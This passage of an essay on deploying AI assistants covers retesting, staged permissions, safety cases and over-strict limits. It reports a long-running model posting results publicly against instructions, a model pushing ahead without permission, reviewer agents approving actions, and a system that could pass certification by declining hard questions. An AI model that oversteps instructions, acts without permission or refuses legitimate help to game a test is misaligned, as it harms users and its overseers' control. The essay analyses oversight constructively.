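Gradual changes in use are harder to catch because no single event signals the need to retest. A company can instead retest when a measurement changes by a set amount, such as when the share of serious conversations doubles. A clinic might track how often staff correct the assistant's drafts. But fewer corrections could mean that the drafts have improved or that staff have stopped reading them. To find out which, the clinic can add a few mistakes to drafts and count how many the staff catch, as long as it removes the rest before the drafts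 reach patients.

A regular review is a useful backstop. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider updating the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These conditions would cover a chatbot that gains access to medical records, but not one whose users start to rely on it more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also concerns catastrophic and systemic risks, which would mostly exclude bad advice to individual patients.

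### Widening permissions in stages

An organisation can limit the harm from an agent's untested behaviour by starting with actions that people can undo. A clinic might first let an agent suggest changes to the appointment book, then let it make them, and only later let it message patients. Engineers can also make some actions easier to reverse, for instance by holding each message for ten minutes or keeping deleted records for a month. Even letting an agent read files can cause harm that nobody can undo, because it may lead to a breach of privacy.

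OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model designed to work on its own for long periods, and monitored what it did. This small-scale use revealed unwanted actions that the existing tests had not captured, such as posting results publicly after an instruction to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

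When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier problem sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is good evidence that a limited release can reveal faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because OpenAI gave no rates and replayed the kind of failure it had designed the safeguards to catch. The results also may not apply to a clinic, where receptionists use AI very differently from OpenAI's researchers.

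A clean record at one stage doesn't show that an agent is ready for the next. An agent that has moved 3,000 appointments without a mistake could still often send patients the wrong test results. Before letting the agent send messages, the clinic can have it draft them for several weeks while staff record which ones they would have stopped.

Stages also take time, and users may not put up with frequent interruptions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that frequent approval requests lead users of OpenAI's coding agent to switch to a mode with no enforced limits. OpenAI instead has a second agent review actions that go beyond the preset limits. In an example based on internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them, and only three ended with a question to the user. This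 is much more convenient, but the approval rate isn't enough to tell how many of the 713 a careful person would have stopped. Someone has to check a sample of the approved actions to find out, giving extra weight to the irreversible ones.

### Asking, declining and referring

Higher stakes should also affect how the system responds to a request. Suppose asking one question, such as whether the user has kidney disease, would reduce the chance of a wrong answer about a drug dose from 5% to 2%. If answering the question takes the user 1 unit of effort and a wrong answer does L units of harm, asking avoids 0.03 × L units of expected harm, so it is worthwhile when L is above about 33. A dosing error meets that threshold, but a bad film recommendation does too little harm to justify a similar question.

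If L is 1,000, the remaining 2% risk still amounts to 20 units of expected harm. Referring the user to a pharmacist is then better if it does less than 20 units of harm, including any help the user misses by not getting an answer. A referral takes a few minutes for someone who lives above a pharmacy, but if the user has nobody to ask, it could easily do more harm than the answer would.

Current evidence gives little reason to leave this judgement to the model. In the tests with artificial penalties, models often failed to become more cautious as the penalty rose, and ChatGPT Health was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Agents can also act with too little caution. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model would push ahead with a task without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes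 in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's tests caught this before release, and one model isn't enough to establish how common the fault is.

Models can ask useful questions when they are designed to. The SymptomAI assistant was more accurate when it interviewed users first, but its designers had decided that it should ask, so the trial doesn't show that a model can tell when the stakes call for a question. Written rules seem safer for known dangers, though they don't cover dangers that nobody thought of. For instance, a rule could require an assistant to ask about warning signs whenever someone reports a sudden headache.

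A system that sometimes declines to answer also needs its own test. Priye and colleagues calculate that testers need 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of certifying that a system errs on fewer than 10% of the cases it answers, if its true error rate is 5%. To certify it separately for 500 kinds of case, they need 600 of each, or 300,000 in all. If the system declines half its cases, they have to collect twice as many. Because the certificate covers only the cases the system answers, a system could pass by declining every hard question, including those from people who urgently needed help. Testers should therefore measure the harm from its refusals too.

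### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is much like a validity argument, but its conclusion is about risk. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. For each wider release, the people in charge would have to write down which uses the case covers, how much harm they are prepared to accept and what evidence supports each step, though a small clinic might need only two pages for this.

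OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for its most advanced models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for training models, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. By November, the company had introduced safety cases as part of a broader process, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. At each stage, the company evaluates whether its protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

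This kind of review happens only when a model moves to a new stage. A public model has no stages left, so the rule alone wouldn't require a new review if millions more people began asking it about drug doses. OpenAI monitors most external uses of its frontier models and might notice the change. A more dependable approach would be to write assumptions about use into the safety case, such as the share of conversations about medicines, and to reopen the case when monitoring shows that one no longer holds.

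The people who write a safety case usually want the release to go ahead, so someone else should try to refute it. OpenAI plans to use AI agents for part of this work. The agents search for misconduct by repeatedly changing a task and watching how the model responds, and the company wants their findings to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases. Such a search can uncover failures too rare to show up in ordinary traffic, but it can't measure how often they would happen there, which an estimate of expected harm requires.

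### People with no alternative

Strict limits can also do harm. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer, or a patient who lives hours from a clinic, may get no help if an assistant declines every serious question. A company has an incentive to overlook this harm, because a wrong answer can lead to a lawsuit and a refusal rarely does.

A limit can apply to just part of a task, however. An assistant can explain what an epilepsy drug does, warn that stopping it suddenly is dangerous and help the user write to a clinic, while declining to draw up a schedule for stopping. It can tell a tenant about a deadline and fill in the form, but cite only cases it has found in a legal database. The company can also relax a limit as evidence comes in. OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards for its long-running model conservative and later adjusted them to interrupt less. But its staff could do the work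 another way in the meantime, and some people who ask a chatbot for help have no alternative.

Graded limits answer much of the objection, but they work best when the assistant knows what other options the user has. It can ask whether someone can see a doctor this week, but some people will say no just to get an answer. Others will turn to a less careful assistant if the limits annoy them, much as programmers switched off the approval requests. We have little direct evidence on how these limits affect people who have no other help. Those people are also the most likely to act on an answer without a second opinion, so a company that can't test every serious use should test their uses early.
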